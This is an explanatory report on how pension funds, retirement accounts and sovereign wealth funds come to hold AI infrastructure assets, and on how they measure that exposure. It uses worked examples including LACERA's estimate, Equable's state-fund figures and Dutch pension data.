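# Pension and Retirement Savings Exposed to AI Infrastructure: Measuring the Risk and Judging It

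## How retirement savings and state funds come to hold AI infrastructure

Pension funds, workplace retirement accounts and state investment funds are among the world's largest owners of shares, bonds and property. Because they invest widely and for decades, they now own a good part of the assets behind the boom in artificial intelligence (AI). AI infrastructure means the chips, data centres, networks and power supply used to train and run AI models. A few very large cloud companies, called hyperscalers, build and rent out most of it. The term usually refers to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. A portfolio's AI exposure is the share of it whose value depends on AI spending or AI income.

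### Who holds the money and who bears a loss

In a defined benefit plan, an employer, called the plan's sponsor, promises each worker a set income in retirement, and trustees invest contributions to fund it. In a defined contribution plan, such as a US 401(k), each worker has an account and retires on whatever it is worth at retirement. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, often financed by oil revenue or budget surpluses.

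The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Global Pension Assets Study* (2026) put pension assets in 22 countries at $68.3 trillion at the end of 2025, about two-thirds of it in the United States. Almazora (2026), in *Retirement assets hit $51.2 trillion as savers keep contributing*, reports newer American figures from the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund industry's trade body. At the end of June 2026, government defined benefit plans held $10.4 trillion and those of private employers held $3.2 trillion. Defined contribution plans held $15 trillion, and individual retirement accounts, which savers open for themselves, held another $19.9 trillion. Savers bear the risk of losses in both of these, which together hold roughly two-thirds of American retirement savings. Sovereign wealth funds are fewer and vary widely in size. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) ranked 109 of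 them, which held $15.1 trillion in total in April 2026, including about $2.1 trillion in Norway's fund.

A market fall immediately reduces the balance of a retirement account. A 35-year-old worker can wait for a recovery and keep buying at lower prices in the meantime, but someone who retires the following spring cannot do either.

In a defined benefit plan, an investment loss lowers the funded ratio rather than the promised pension. The funded ratio is the plan's assets divided by the present value of the benefits it owes, meaning the sum that would cover them if invested today at an assumed rate of return. When the ratio drops, the sponsor has to contribute more, usually over many years, and if the sponsor is a government, taxpayers provide the money. The Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) put the average funded ratio of 253 large US state and municipal systems at 85.0%,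 with a combined shortfall of $1.13 trillion. Their employers now contribute a record 31.83 cents for every dollar of payroll, of which 22.42 cents pays down existing shortfalls. A loss on AI holdings would add to those shortfalls. Workers can share the cost if the sponsor raises their contributions or offers new staff a smaller pension.

Most sovereign wealth funds owe nobody a set income, so a loss leaves less money for the state budget or for later generations. Some are also instruments of national strategy, increasingly so according to IE University, and a government that wants a place in the AI industry may accept a lower return than a pension trustee could justify.

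### Index funds and private funds

Much of the AI exposure in these portfolios arrived without anyone deciding to buy AI. The reason is the cap-weighted index, a list of securities in which each company's share is proportional to its market value:

weight of a company = its market value ÷ the total market value of all companies in the index

Suppose an index contains two companies worth $100 billion each, so each has a weight of one half. (Index providers usually count only the free float, meaning the shares that the public can trade.) If the first company doubles in price and the second stays flat, the first makes up two-thirds of the index. A passive fund, which copies an index instead of choosing securities, then has two-thirds of its money in the first company without its manager making a trade, and new savings are invested at the new weights. Managers who choose their own securities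 also have a reason to hold the biggest companies, because trustees judge them against the same index, and a manager who holds much less of those companies risks trailing it for years.

American savers invest in these indexes mainly through mutual funds. Almazora reports that mutual funds manage $6.2 trillion of the $10.8 trillion in 401(k) accounts, including $3.7 trillion in share funds and $1.7 trillion in mixed funds. Mixed funds include target date funds, which move savers from shares towards bonds as retirement approaches. By no means all of this money is invested passively, but a saver who accepts the plan's default fund will usually own the hyperscalers at close to their market weight.

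With private funds, someone does have to decide to invest. These funds buy companies (private equity), infrastructure or property, or make loans outside banks and the public bond market (private credit). The investor first signs a commitment to provide, say, $100 million. The fund's manager then demands the money in parts over several years, as deals come up. Each demand is a capital call, and an investor who fails to pay one faces penalties under the contract. A pension fund that committed money to a data-centre fund in a good year may therefore have to keep paying for construction in a bad year, and may have to sell other assets to do so.

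Prices in this part of a portfolio are also less certain, because there is no daily market and managers estimate them from valuation models. According to the Equable Institute, 27.1% of US public pension assets were priced this way in 2025, up from an average of 9.0% in 2001–2007. Global SWF data reproduced by the CFA Institute show that public pension and sovereign funds worldwide held $2.8 trillion in private markets in 2014 and $6.8 trillion in 2023. *Global Pension Asset Allocations and Debt Markets* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2026) links part of the shift to falling interest rates. It finds that where government bond yields declined, pension funds held fewer bonds and more mutual funds and foreign assets. The paper presents this cause as a hypothesis, and it is plausible, since a fund that needs to earn 7% a year cannot do so from a bond that pays 2%.

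### How large the buildout is, and who believes in it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four hyperscalers expect to spend a total of $720–740 billion in 2026: Amazon about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In January, they expected to spend about $640 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

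Forecasts keep rising too. The rating agency Moody's expected in May that capex would approach $1 trillion in 2027, according to the pension adviser Meketa's *What if AI Is Not a Bubble?* (2026). In December S&P Global Market Intelligence forecast that the five largest hyperscalers would spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, up from its August estimate of $5.3 trillion, according to *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

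These totals measure AI infrastructure only roughly. Amazon's capex includes warehouses and delivery, and its cloud arm accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. The totals can also miss buildings that a hyperscaler rents. Meta is funding 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the finished sites.

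The companies expect the spending to pay off. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in October that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years and reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. Sales give his forecast some support. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, notes that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%, and that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply. Meketa makes the case from an investor's perspective, noting that the seven largest US technology companies earn profit margins of about 23%, against 10% for the rest of the S&P 500. Their shares trade at 28 to 30 times forecast earnings, compared with 66 times for the Nasdaq at its peak in March 2000, though Meketa concedes that estimates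 of the peak figure vary. It expects some companies to justify their spending and others to fail, with no general collapse.

Jeremy Grantham of the fund manager GMO disagrees. According to Meketa, he calls a market a bubble when prices are two standard deviations above their long-run trend, and he concludes that US shares have been that high for a long time. He adds that AI capex has outgrown even the railway boom as a share of GDP. Officials have been more guarded. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) described US share valuations as close to the most stretched since the dot-com bubble. In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) rate the risks to financial stability as moderate but think the boom can last only if AI firms meet very high earnings expectations.

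Both camps can accept that demand is strong today, but they disagree about whether it will stay strong, at good enough prices, for long enough to recover the cost of the equipment. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking gear, to which it assigns a useful life of six years. While a railway's owners could wait decades for traffic, Alphabet has to recover the cost of a server bought in 2026 by about 2032.

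### Being exposed to AI and paying for it

Until recently the hyperscalers hardly needed outside money. Operating cash flow is what a business takes in after its running costs; free cash flow is what remains after capex. Fitzgerald's four companies had free cash flow of $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, so as a group they still covered all of their capex themselves. But that was down from $209.1 billion a year earlier, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than it took in. S&P Global Market Intelligence now finds that expected capex uses up the five hyperscalers' entire operating cash flow in fiscal years 2026 to 2028, leaving nothing for dividends or share buybacks unless they borrow or issue shares. This weakens the reason for calm that Meketa gave in May, which was that the companies could fund themselves.

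The rest of the industry relies far more on external finance. The Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on all AI infrastructure will exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from external finance, mostly debt.

When a pension fund buys Microsoft shares on the stock exchange, it pays the investor who sells them, not Microsoft. The fund is now exposed to AI, since it will lose money if Microsoft's data centres disappoint, but it has not paid for any of them. The same is true when it buys a bond second-hand. A fund does give money to the builders when it buys newly issued bonds or shares, such as the $35 billion of stock that Meta sold in October 2026, according to the newsletter Second Order in *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). Money also reaches them through private funds that build data centres or lend to those who do, and through direct stakes, where an investor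 buys into a company or project without going through a fund. Abu Dhabi's MGX has taken direct stakes in OpenAI and in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI leads.

Owning a company's existing shares is not entirely separate from financing its construction. A high share price lets a company raise a given sum by issuing fewer shares, so investors who hold the price up help it a little. The cash a hyperscaler spends on construction also ultimately belongs to its shareholders, who might otherwise have received it as dividends. But the two positions call for different decisions. A fund can sell its existing shares in a day without disrupting construction. A fund with an unpaid commitment must supply the money, and if it declines to make another commitment, a particular project may have to find funding elsewhere.

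Funds' existing holdings in AI-related companies are much larger than their new investment in AI infrastructure. The Equable Institute found that 23 large US public pension funds had at least 8.6% of their assets in a basket of 50 AI-related companies, and it estimates that US public plans as a whole have between $513 billion and $642 billion in such companies. The accounting firm PwC estimates that the world's 200 largest public pension and sovereign funds put $66 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, as Chief Investment Officer reported in *Sovereign Fund, Public Pension Assets to Rise to $58.7T*. These dollar figures don't give an exact ratio, because one measures holdings and the other a single year's investment, and they cover different funds. But the gap is wide, and it would be wider if the estimate of holdings covered the same funds as PwC's.

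### The model fund

The model fund is an invented defined benefit plan with $10 billion of assets and $11.8 billion of liabilities. Every part of it can be exposed to AI.

| Asset class | Share of the model fund | How AI gets in | Who receives the fund's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shares | 45% | Hyperscalers and chipmakers in a cap-weighted index | The previous shareholder, except in new issues |
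| Bonds | 25% | Debt of hyperscalers and power companies | The borrower if the bond is new, otherwise the previous holder |
| Private equity | 10% | AI start-ups and their suppliers | The company for new shares, the seller in a buyout |
| Infrastructure | 8% | Data centres and the power plants that serve them | The builder of a new site, the seller of an old one |
| Real estate | 7% | Data-centre land and buildings | As for infrastructure |
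| Private credit | 5% | Loans to data-centre owners and developers | The borrower |

The model fund's mix is typical of an American public plan. The last four rows total 30%, and the Equable Institute finds that most states keep between 20% and 40% of their pension money in alternative assets like these. The fund's funded ratio is also close to the US average. It holds more in private assets than the typical pension fund abroad. Across the seven largest pension markets, the Thinking Ahead Institute reports an average of 48% in shares, 31% in bonds, 19% in other assets and 3% in cash. The last four rows usually don't apply to a saver with a 401(k), since most such accounts hold only funds of listed shares and bonds. The first row matters more to that saver, because no sponsor will make up the loss.

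## Deciding what counts as AI exposure

The model fund's trustees can look up its share of Japanese equities or government bonds, but not its AI exposure. Countries, asset classes and industries have settled labels, and AI spans all three. The usual industry classification puts Nvidia in information technology, Alphabet and Meta in communication services, Amazon in consumer goods and the power companies in utilities. 赵, in *如何回避AI？*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting from September 2026, notes that there is no uniform standard and that the term can mean a pure chipmaker or an ordinary company that uses AI.

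Goldman Sachs, in the same account, puts chipmakers, hyperscalers and other AI infrastructure companies at about 40% of the value of the S&P 500. Benham and MacLellan, in *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question*, use a broader definition and get about 48% for the MSCI USA, a very similar index. Some of the gap may come from prices, since their figure dates from April. For every $1 billion of American shares, the two estimates of AI exposure differ by $80 million.

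An analyst also has to decide whether to count a whole company or only part of it. Benham and Giordano (2026) point out in *Market Concentration and the Case for Deliberate Exposure* that the largest technology firms resemble conglomerates with several lines of business. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of a company that earns 30% of its profit from AI. Its exposure is $100 million if the whole company counts and $30 million if only the AI share does. The pension adviser Marsh takes something like the second approach. 赵 reports that Marsh spent six months building a system that uses AI agents to trace the sources of companies' revenue and profit. Counting only the AI share is more precise, but it will often understate the risk, because much of a hyperscaler's share price depends on AI income that investors expect but the company does not yet earn.

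### Tight, moderate and wide

Benham and MacLellan, who both work at Meketa, set out three scopes, each of which adds companies to the one before.

The tight scope covers only firms that design or make computing hardware. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them, are clear cases. Two analysts working separately would produce almost the same list, and a cut in orders would affect these companies at once. But a fund could own a power plant whose only customer is a data centre and report no exposure from it.

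The moderate scope adds companies that benefit from AI firms' capital expenditure, such as power generators, makers of grid equipment and specialist data-centre developers. It could include Constellation Energy, which runs nuclear plants, and GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines. This scope suits a trustee who wants to know what an overbuild would cost, since all of these companies lose business if the hyperscalers stop building. It is harder to decide whether to include a utility that sells 10% of its power to data centres. The hyperscalers design some chips but mostly buy other companies' hardware, so a strict reader could leave them out of the tight scope. The moderate scope must include them, because Meketa could hardly reach 48% of the American market otherwise.

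The wide scope adds indirect beneficiaries and companies that AI may hurt, including established firms whose competitive position depends on how well they adopt it. A bank that automates its customer service would qualify. There is some evidence that adopters belong in a risk review. *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, finds that companies that invest more in AI have rising betas, meaning that their shares move more strongly with the market. It finds no similar effect for robotics, other IT or research spending. But beta measures sensitivity to the whole market rather than dependence on AI, so the result is a poor reason to count a bank's full value as AI exposure.

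The wide scope also has no natural stopping point. 赵 describes how even US Treasury bonds can be linked to AI, because data centres raise demand for electricity, which raises expected inflation, which moves bond yields. By that reasoning, almost everything in the model fund counts as AI exposure, so the exposure figure is useless.

The same choice comes up within the data centre industry. MSCI's *The Rise and Concentration Risk of Data Centers in Private Markets* uses one index of 584 companies and assets and another of only the 200 that physically operate the sites, together worth about $81.5 billion.

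### How one pension fund measured itself

The Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association (LACERA) runs a pension fund of about $94 billion. Its trustees discussed AI at their May 2026 meeting, and staff presented an estimate on 8 July. The papers, published as LACERA's *A Regular Meeting of the Board of Investments* (2026), explain how they made it. Staff classed a company or asset as AI-related if it met at least one of three criteria:

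- it generates revenue from AI products or services;
- it provides AI infrastructure and development;
- its use of AI affects its revenues, costs or competitive position.

Staff first collected AI exposure figures from the fund's outside managers and holdings data from its own risk systems. They then developed a method with two parts. In the bottom-up part, they marked the AI-related holdings in the managers' portfolios for each asset class, using sector analysis and the investment teams' knowledge, and added them up. In the top-down part, they applied the AI classification of MSCI, an index and analytics company, to the whole plan's holdings on MSCI's risk platform. Next, they put the figures for all asset classes into one framework. Finally, each asset-class team checked that its numbers looked reasonable, and staff compared the results with MSCI's.

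The estimates rest on data from March 2026. Percentages are shares of each category.

| Category | Low estimate | High estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 13% ($5.63 billion) | 30% ($12.62 billion) | $6.99 billion |
| Credit | 5% ($0.54 billion) | 17% ($1.99 billion) | $1.45 billion |
| Real assets and inflation hedges | 2% ($0.34 billion) | 3% ($0.40 billion) | $0.06 billion |
| Risk reduction and mitigation | 3% ($0.56 billion) | 8% ($1.79 billion) | $1.23 billion |
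| Total fund | 8% ($7.07 billion) | 19% ($16.80 billion) | $9.73 billion |

The high estimate is more than twice the low one, and growth assets, mainly listed shares and private equity, account for 72% of the difference. Staff present both estimates as results of the bottom-up count, with MSCI's classification as a check. They do not state which holdings are only in the high estimate, though they warn in their covering memo that results may vary with methodology, asset class, data availability and classification assumptions.

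The third criterion probably caused much of the spread. By 2026 AI affected the costs of almost every large company to some degree, so an analyst who read the criterion literally would get a very long list, while one who applied it only to firms that AI had already transformed would get a short one.

LACERA also manages a trust that pays for retirees' health care, and staff measured its AI exposure in the same exercise. They estimated 27% to 32% for the trust's growth assets and 12% to 17% for the trust as a whole. The high estimates for growth assets are close (30% for the pension fund and 32% for the trust), but the low ones are 14 percentage points apart, so something particular to the pension fund seems to have pulled its low estimate down. Unlisted companies may be the reason, since the data on them are thin and a cautious analyst might leave out what cannot be confirmed.

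So the range of 8% to 19% is not a statistical margin of error, and its midpoint is not a best estimate. Staff call the estimates indicative. Jonathan Grabel, LACERA's chief investment officer, told Bloomberg that he did not want the pursuit of perfection to get in the way of insight, according to 赵. That is reasonable for learning whether the exposure is large, since even the low figure is $7 billion, but the range is too wide for enforcing a limit. If LACERA's board capped AI exposure at 15% of the fund, these figures would not show whether the fund was over the cap.

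Randazzo writes in *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions* that LACERA's staff realised the fund had unintentionally become concentrated in AI. The staff's memo and slides do not include that conclusion, or any view on whether 8% or 19% is too much. The only next step they list is to keep monitoring and refining the estimate.

### Exposure beyond the benchmark

The same holdings can also produce a large figure or one close to zero, depending on whether the analyst subtracts the benchmark:

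absolute exposure = AI holdings ÷ total portfolio

excess exposure = absolute exposure − AI share of the benchmark

Suppose AI companies make up 30% of the global share index, the model fund's $4.5 billion of shares copy that index exactly, and nothing else in the fund or its benchmark is exposed to AI. The fund's absolute exposure is $1.35 billion, or 13.5% of its assets, and its excess exposure is zero. If the AI companies then lost 40% of their value while everything else stayed flat, the fund would lose $540 million. Its shortfall would grow from $1.8 billion to $2.34 billion, but its performance report would show that it had matched its benchmark.

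Analysts can estimate a fund's excess exposure without seeing its holdings. Markov Processes International's *MPI Transparency Lab* uses reported returns, even annual ones, to infer what pension funds and university endowments effectively own. The method is factor analysis, which estimates how strongly a fund's returns move with those of various markets or themes. 赵 reports that the company applied it to about 50 large pension funds and found an average excess AI exposure close to zero.

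This finding is compatible with very large AI holdings. *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*, from Chief Investment Officer, reports Equable's newer estimate that the 25 largest US public systems held between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies, a group that includes Apple and Tesla. Equable measured what the funds own, while Markov Processes International measured how far they depart from their benchmarks. Most of these funds invest heavily through cap-weighted indexes, so they can own a lot of AI stock and still differ little from the market.

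A trustee who wants to know how much the fund could lose, and whether the sponsor could make up the loss, needs the absolute figure. The excess figure is useful for judging whether a manager has taken more AI exposure than the benchmark has, but a board that hears only that its excess exposure is near zero will feel safer than it should. One reason is that typical portfolios can themselves be exposed to AI. Thomas Salopek, a strategist at JPMorgan, modelled four typical institutional portfolios and found, according to 赵, that all of them had recently moved with AI risk factors.

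The average also hides differences between funds. If one fund is five points above its benchmark and another is five points below, the average is zero. Estimates for a single fund are even rougher if they use annual returns, because the AI boom has provided only a few years of data.

The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest US public pension fund, shows how far the measures can diverge. A table in Chief Investment Officer lists its holdings in listed AI companies at $65.2 billion in June 2026, or 10.4% of its assets. 金融界's *美国最大公务员退休基金减持科技巨头 总仓位下降26%* (2026) reports that CalPERS cut its direct holdings in the seven largest technology companies by 26% in the first half of the year, while raising its allocation to private equity. Yet Markov Processes International found that the fund's excess AI exposure had been climbing in recent years, mainly because of stakes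 in large unlisted companies, which a count of listed shares would miss.

Returns can also reveal links between companies that their descriptions do not. SimCorp's *We found the AI risk factor* reports that AI-linked shares increasingly move together, so risk models built on company characteristics may understate the concentration in a portfolio that looks diversified. SimCorp sells risk software and has a commercial interest in this finding. A board can test it cheaply by asking its risk provider for two estimates, one based on returns and one on company characteristics.

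### Companies that AI may harm

Most counts of AI exposure are lists of expected winners. Randazzo, executive director of the Equable Institute, points out that pension funds also have large positions in industries whose profits AI is changing, including logistics, financial services, legal services, healthcare administration and media. A fund could lose money on these even if its AI shares did well. Neither the tight nor the moderate scope covers that risk.

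The wide scope does cover it, but it adds companies that AI helps to companies that AI hurts. Suppose the model fund holds $300 million of chipmakers and $100 million of companies that run call centres, for a wide exposure of $400 million. If AI works as well as its builders hope, the chipmakers gain while the call centres lose their customers. The chipmakers fall if AI spending disappoints, though the call centres may then recover. No single outcome puts the whole $400 million at risk for the same reason, so a board is better served by separate totals for holdings that need AI to succeed and holdings that it threatens. LACERA's third criterion has the same drawback, since a company meets it whether AI helps or hurts.

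The two columns should not simply be netted against each other, though, because the call-centre shares would probably fall too in a general sell-off. Benham and MacLellan warn that assets may move together more closely under stress than portfolio models assume.

Results could differ widely even among the companies meant to benefit from AI. Meketa describes a possible outcome in which model developers such as Anthropic or OpenAI win, infrastructure and energy companies with contracted income also do well, and many speculative ventures that build applications never earn back their cost of capital. A fund with 15% in those infrastructure and energy companies would report the same AI exposure as a fund with 15% in the speculative ventures.

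### Errors to look for

The most common way to get a meaningless total is to define AI exposure differently for different asset classes. Suppose the model fund's infrastructure team counts a $50 million stake in a power plant that supplies data centres, while its equity team uses a narrower list and leaves out $50 million of shares in a listed power company with the same customers. Each team's rule is defensible, but the sum of their figures doesn't measure exposure under either rule. Benham and MacLellan make the same point, that the picture is inconsistent even if every individual measurement is accurate. A trustee can check by picking one kind of company, such as a power generator, and asking how each team treated it.

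Old data are harder to avoid. Global shares returned 14.9% in the three months to the end of June, so LACERA's March figures were out of date by the time the board saw them in July. John (2026), in *'There is no escaping'*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell 47% in the autumn, which makes any count from the spring or summer a poor guide to what a fund holds in December. Valuations of private assets are older still. CalPERS notes that the private-market values in its June 2026 results date from the end of March, and Benham and MacLellan combine April figures for public markets with figures from the previous December for private ones. Analysts can reprice listed holdings in an afternoon, but they should give the date of any private valuation they cannot update. Monte Tarbox, who heads investment for New York City's pension funds, told Bloomberg that even the best map of a portfolio can quickly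 go out of date, and that funds need to reassess more often and in more detail.

Managers who report their own AI exposure can gain from the answer. Tarbox recently turned down a private equity fund because it held too much AI, according to 赵. A manager who hears about that has a reason to define AI narrowly when a pension fund asks, and one selling to a client enthusiastic about AI has a reason to define it broadly. LACERA began with figures from its managers and asked its own asset-class teams whether they looked reasonable, but teams that oversee a manager are not well placed to doubt its figures. The comparison with MSCI's classification was the more independent check.

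Some funds could not make such a check. Royal (2026), in *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?*, quotes Randazzo as saying that some public pensions lack good regular reporting on where their listed shares are. A fund in that position should ask each manager for a dated list of holdings and their values, then apply its own scope for AI exposure to it.

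## Measuring exposure held through share indexes

The model fund keeps 45% of its money in global shares, so a measurement should begin there. Shares are also the easiest part to measure, because they have daily prices and index providers publish company weights. A trustee can get a fair estimate in an afternoon.

### How a weight grows without a decision

Suppose a passive fund has $100 million in an index where one company has a weight of 8%. It owns $8 million of that company and $92 million of the others. The company's share price then doubles while every other price stays the same. The holding is now worth $16 million and the whole fund $108 million, so the weight is 16 ÷ 108, or 14.8%. The fund owns exactly as many shares as before. In general, when the rest of the index stands still:

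new weight = old weight × (1 + price change) ÷ (1 + old weight × price change)

The next saver who puts in $1,000 buys $148 of the company instead of $80. A fund with a fixed 8% limit would have to sell about $7.4 million of the shares to get back to it. A plain cap-weighted fund has no such limit, so the company's weight can keep rising.

The formula also works for falling prices. John reports that Nvidia closed at a record $239.24 on 6 October 2026 and at $125.53 on 20 November. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned abruptly on 12 November. The shares jumped 31% on 23 November, when the board voted to reinstate him, but ended the month about 36% below the record. If the shares of a company with an 8% weight in a fund fall by 36% and other prices stay the same, the company's weight drops to 5.3%. The fund is less exposed to the company, but only because it has lost 2.9% of its value.

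### The effective number of stocks

An index of 500 companies sounds diversified, but the count says nothing about how the money is spread. The effective number of stocks does:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If all 500 companies weigh 0.2%, the squares add up to 0.002 and the effective number is 500. If ten companies instead weigh 4% each and the other 490 split the remaining 60% equally (about 0.12% each), the ten contribute 10 × 0.04² = 0.016 to the sum and the 490 contribute about 0.0007. The effective number is then 1 ÷ 0.0167, or about 60, so a fund that owns this index is as concentrated as one that splits its money equally among 60 companies. In the example of the company whose price doubled, the effective number falls from 124 to 43 if the other 499 companies are all the same size.

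The formula treats each company as a separate risk, so it overstates diversification if the largest companies all depend on AI spending. Treating the ten companies at 4% as a single holding of 40% gives a sum of about 0.161 and an effective number of 6. The true effective number is between 6 and 60, because AI companies don't always rise and fall together. Huang's resignation, for instance, was a much bigger problem for Nvidia than for Amazon.

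### Weights in the main indexes

The most common shorthand for big technology is the Magnificent Seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. They are an imperfect stand-in for AI because they include Tesla and leave out the chipmakers Broadcom and TSMC. Their weights in the table come from *Risico's voor financiële instellingen door de blootstelling aan techaandelen* (van der Jagt, 2025), an analysis for the Dutch central bank. The 40% is the Goldman Sachs estimate from September. OMFIF's *The global market tilt towards AI* (2026) gives TSMC's weight, and the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026) gives the combined weight of TSMC and the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix.

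| Index | Companies counted | Weight | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | Magnificent Seven | about 35% | late 2025 |
| S&P 500 | Chipmakers, hyperscalers and other AI infrastructure | about 40% | September 2026 |
| MSCI World (developed countries) | Magnificent Seven | 24% | late 2025 |
| MSCI Emerging Markets | TSMC | 14.4% | May 2026 |
| MSCI Emerging Markets | TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix | about 30% | July 2026 |

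The MSCI All Country World Index (ACWI) combines developed and emerging markets. American companies make up a little over 60% of it and emerging markets a little over a tenth. If AI companies are 40% of the American part and 30% of the emerging part, these would account for about 28% of the ACWI. AI companies in other developed markets, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML, bring the total close to 30%. This rough estimate supports the 30% used in the model fund's arithmetic.

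Investors used to buy emerging-market shares partly to diversify away from American technology, but this works less well now. AdvisorAnalyst's *Rethinking Diversification in an AI-Driven World* reports that Korea and Taiwan make up nearly half of the emerging-markets index, about double their weight in 2020. According to OMFIF's article, China had more than 40% of emerging-market indexes only a few years ago, but Taiwan has since overtaken it and now competes with the UK to be the third-largest country in the ACWI. A fund that spreads its money across countries by market value therefore becomes more exposed to AI.

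Today's concentration is usually compared with the dot-com boom, and MSCI's *Scenario Analysis* (2025) finds it reminiscent of that period. At the peak in March 2000, technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500, and the ten largest companies in any sector made up about a quarter. Those ten included General Electric, ExxonMobil and Walmart, which had little to do with the internet. The seven companies that made up 35% of the index in late 2025 had a larger share than the top ten did in 2000, and they have more in common with each other.

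AI shares have fallen since most of the figures in the table were taken, so their weights in December are probably lower. MSCI calculates that AI shares lost more than $6 trillion between 30 September and 6 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026).

### What American public funds report

Equable's autumn study uses funds' shareholdings rather than index weights, drawing on the Form 13F reports of the 25 largest public pension funds. Large investors file this form with the US Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter to list their US-traded shares. Where a fund did not file one, Equable projected its exposure from its annual list of shareholdings. *Equable Analysis* (Equable Institute, 2026) puts state and local pension funds' investment in AI-related companies at between $578.1 billion and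 $706.6 billion. John gives this as 9% to 11% of their $6.42 trillion of assets at the end of June.

Chief Investment Officer attributes the whole sum to the 25 largest funds, but those funds together hold less than $500 billion of AI shares. The ten most exposed funds hold $300 billion, out of total assets of about $2.5 trillion. According to Randazzo, the 25 largest funds have roughly 67.6% of all public plan assets, or about $4.3 trillion, which leaves about $1.9 trillion for the other fifteen. None of the fifteen can have more than 10.4% in AI companies, because that is the share of the tenth-ranked fund, so together they hold less than $200 billion of AI shares. The range makes sense only as an estimate for all state and local funds, and Equable probably applied the share it found in the largest funds to the rest.

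The rise since Equable's July estimate also looks smaller as a percentage. The July range of $513 billion to $642 billion is 8% to 10% of the same $6.42 trillion, so the rise is one percentage point.

About 85% of the exposure is in 15 companies. The Magnificent Seven account for 63.3%. Another 21.8% is in Broadcom, Micron, Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA and SpaceX, all of which except SpaceX, a recent listing, are in the S&P 500. The ten funds with the largest shares of their assets in AI companies at the end of June were:

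| Fund | Share of assets | AI holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado PERA (public employees) | 18.7% | $14.3 billion |
| Minnesota State Board of Investment | 17.4% | $18.6 billion |
| New York City pension funds | 14.8% | $42.5 billion |
| New York State Teachers | 14.6% | $23.8 billion |
| New York State Common Retirement Fund | 11.5% | $34.1 billion |
| Florida State Board of Administration | 11.1% | $26.3 billion |
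| Wisconsin Investment Board | 11.1% | $16.5 billion |
| CalSTRS (California teachers) | 11.0% | $46.2 billion |
| Ohio PERS (public employees) | 10.7% | $12.7 billion |
| CalPERS | 10.4% | $65.2 billion |

Colorado's share is nearly twice that of CalPERS, but the ranking may partly reflect who manages the money. Randazzo warned that the spring count missed listed shares run by outside managers. If the autumn count also misses them, a fund that runs its shares in-house will rank above an equally exposed fund that hires outside managers. The study also doesn't fully count private equity, loans or bonds, and Equable doesn't define an AI-related company.

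The undercount may be large. John cites a Reason Foundation estimate that Nvidia makes up about 2.5% of the average public pension fund's assets. Equable's total for Nvidia is $47.3 billion, or 1.1% of the assets of the 25 largest funds. The two figures may differ in date and method, but a fund with 45% of its assets in shares would hold about 2.5% in Nvidia if the company made up 5.6% of its share portfolio. That weight is plausible for a fund that follows an index, so actual exposure may exceed Equable's upper figure.

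### Dutch and Norwegian funds

DNB's *Dutch financial institutions invest heavily in volatile tech stocks* (2025) gives the Dutch central bank's figures for technology companies in general, not AI alone. Dutch pension funds held more than €150 billion in technology shares on 31 July 2025. That was almost 43% of their listed shares but only 8% of their total assets, because listed shares were less than a fifth of those assets on this measure. If the model fund's shares had the same mix, technology would be 19% of its assets.

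The weight of the Magnificent Seven in Dutch pension funds' share portfolios rose from 7% in January 2020 to 19% in July 2025. Rising prices explain only part of this increase. Van der Jagt finds that the funds also bought more of the shares, and more than tripled their number of Nvidia shares in five years. An index fund buys more shares when members pay in new money, but contributions alone can't explain a tripling, so some managers or boards must have shifted money towards these companies. The funds also differ widely, and several hold more than half of their share portfolio in technology. In 2025 the funds sold a net €12 billion of American shares, which DNB (2026) links partly to rebalancing after years of rising prices.

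*Dutch pension funds face tech reckoning, warns central bank*, from the investment site Top1000funds, reports that PME, a €60 billion fund for the metal and technology industries, puts no more than 3% of its share portfolio into any one company. Technology therefore makes up about 25% of its shares, well below the central bank's average of 43%. PME's strategist Daan Spaargaren said the Magnificent Seven were about 4.5% of total assets, or €2.7 billion, and that the fund would lose about €1.4 billion if they halved in value. In November 2026, Cedar News' *AI-teleurstelling op beurzen kan pensioenfondsen raken, zegt DNB* reported that the central bank was still concerned that doubts about technology valuations could have serious consequences for Dutch pension funds.

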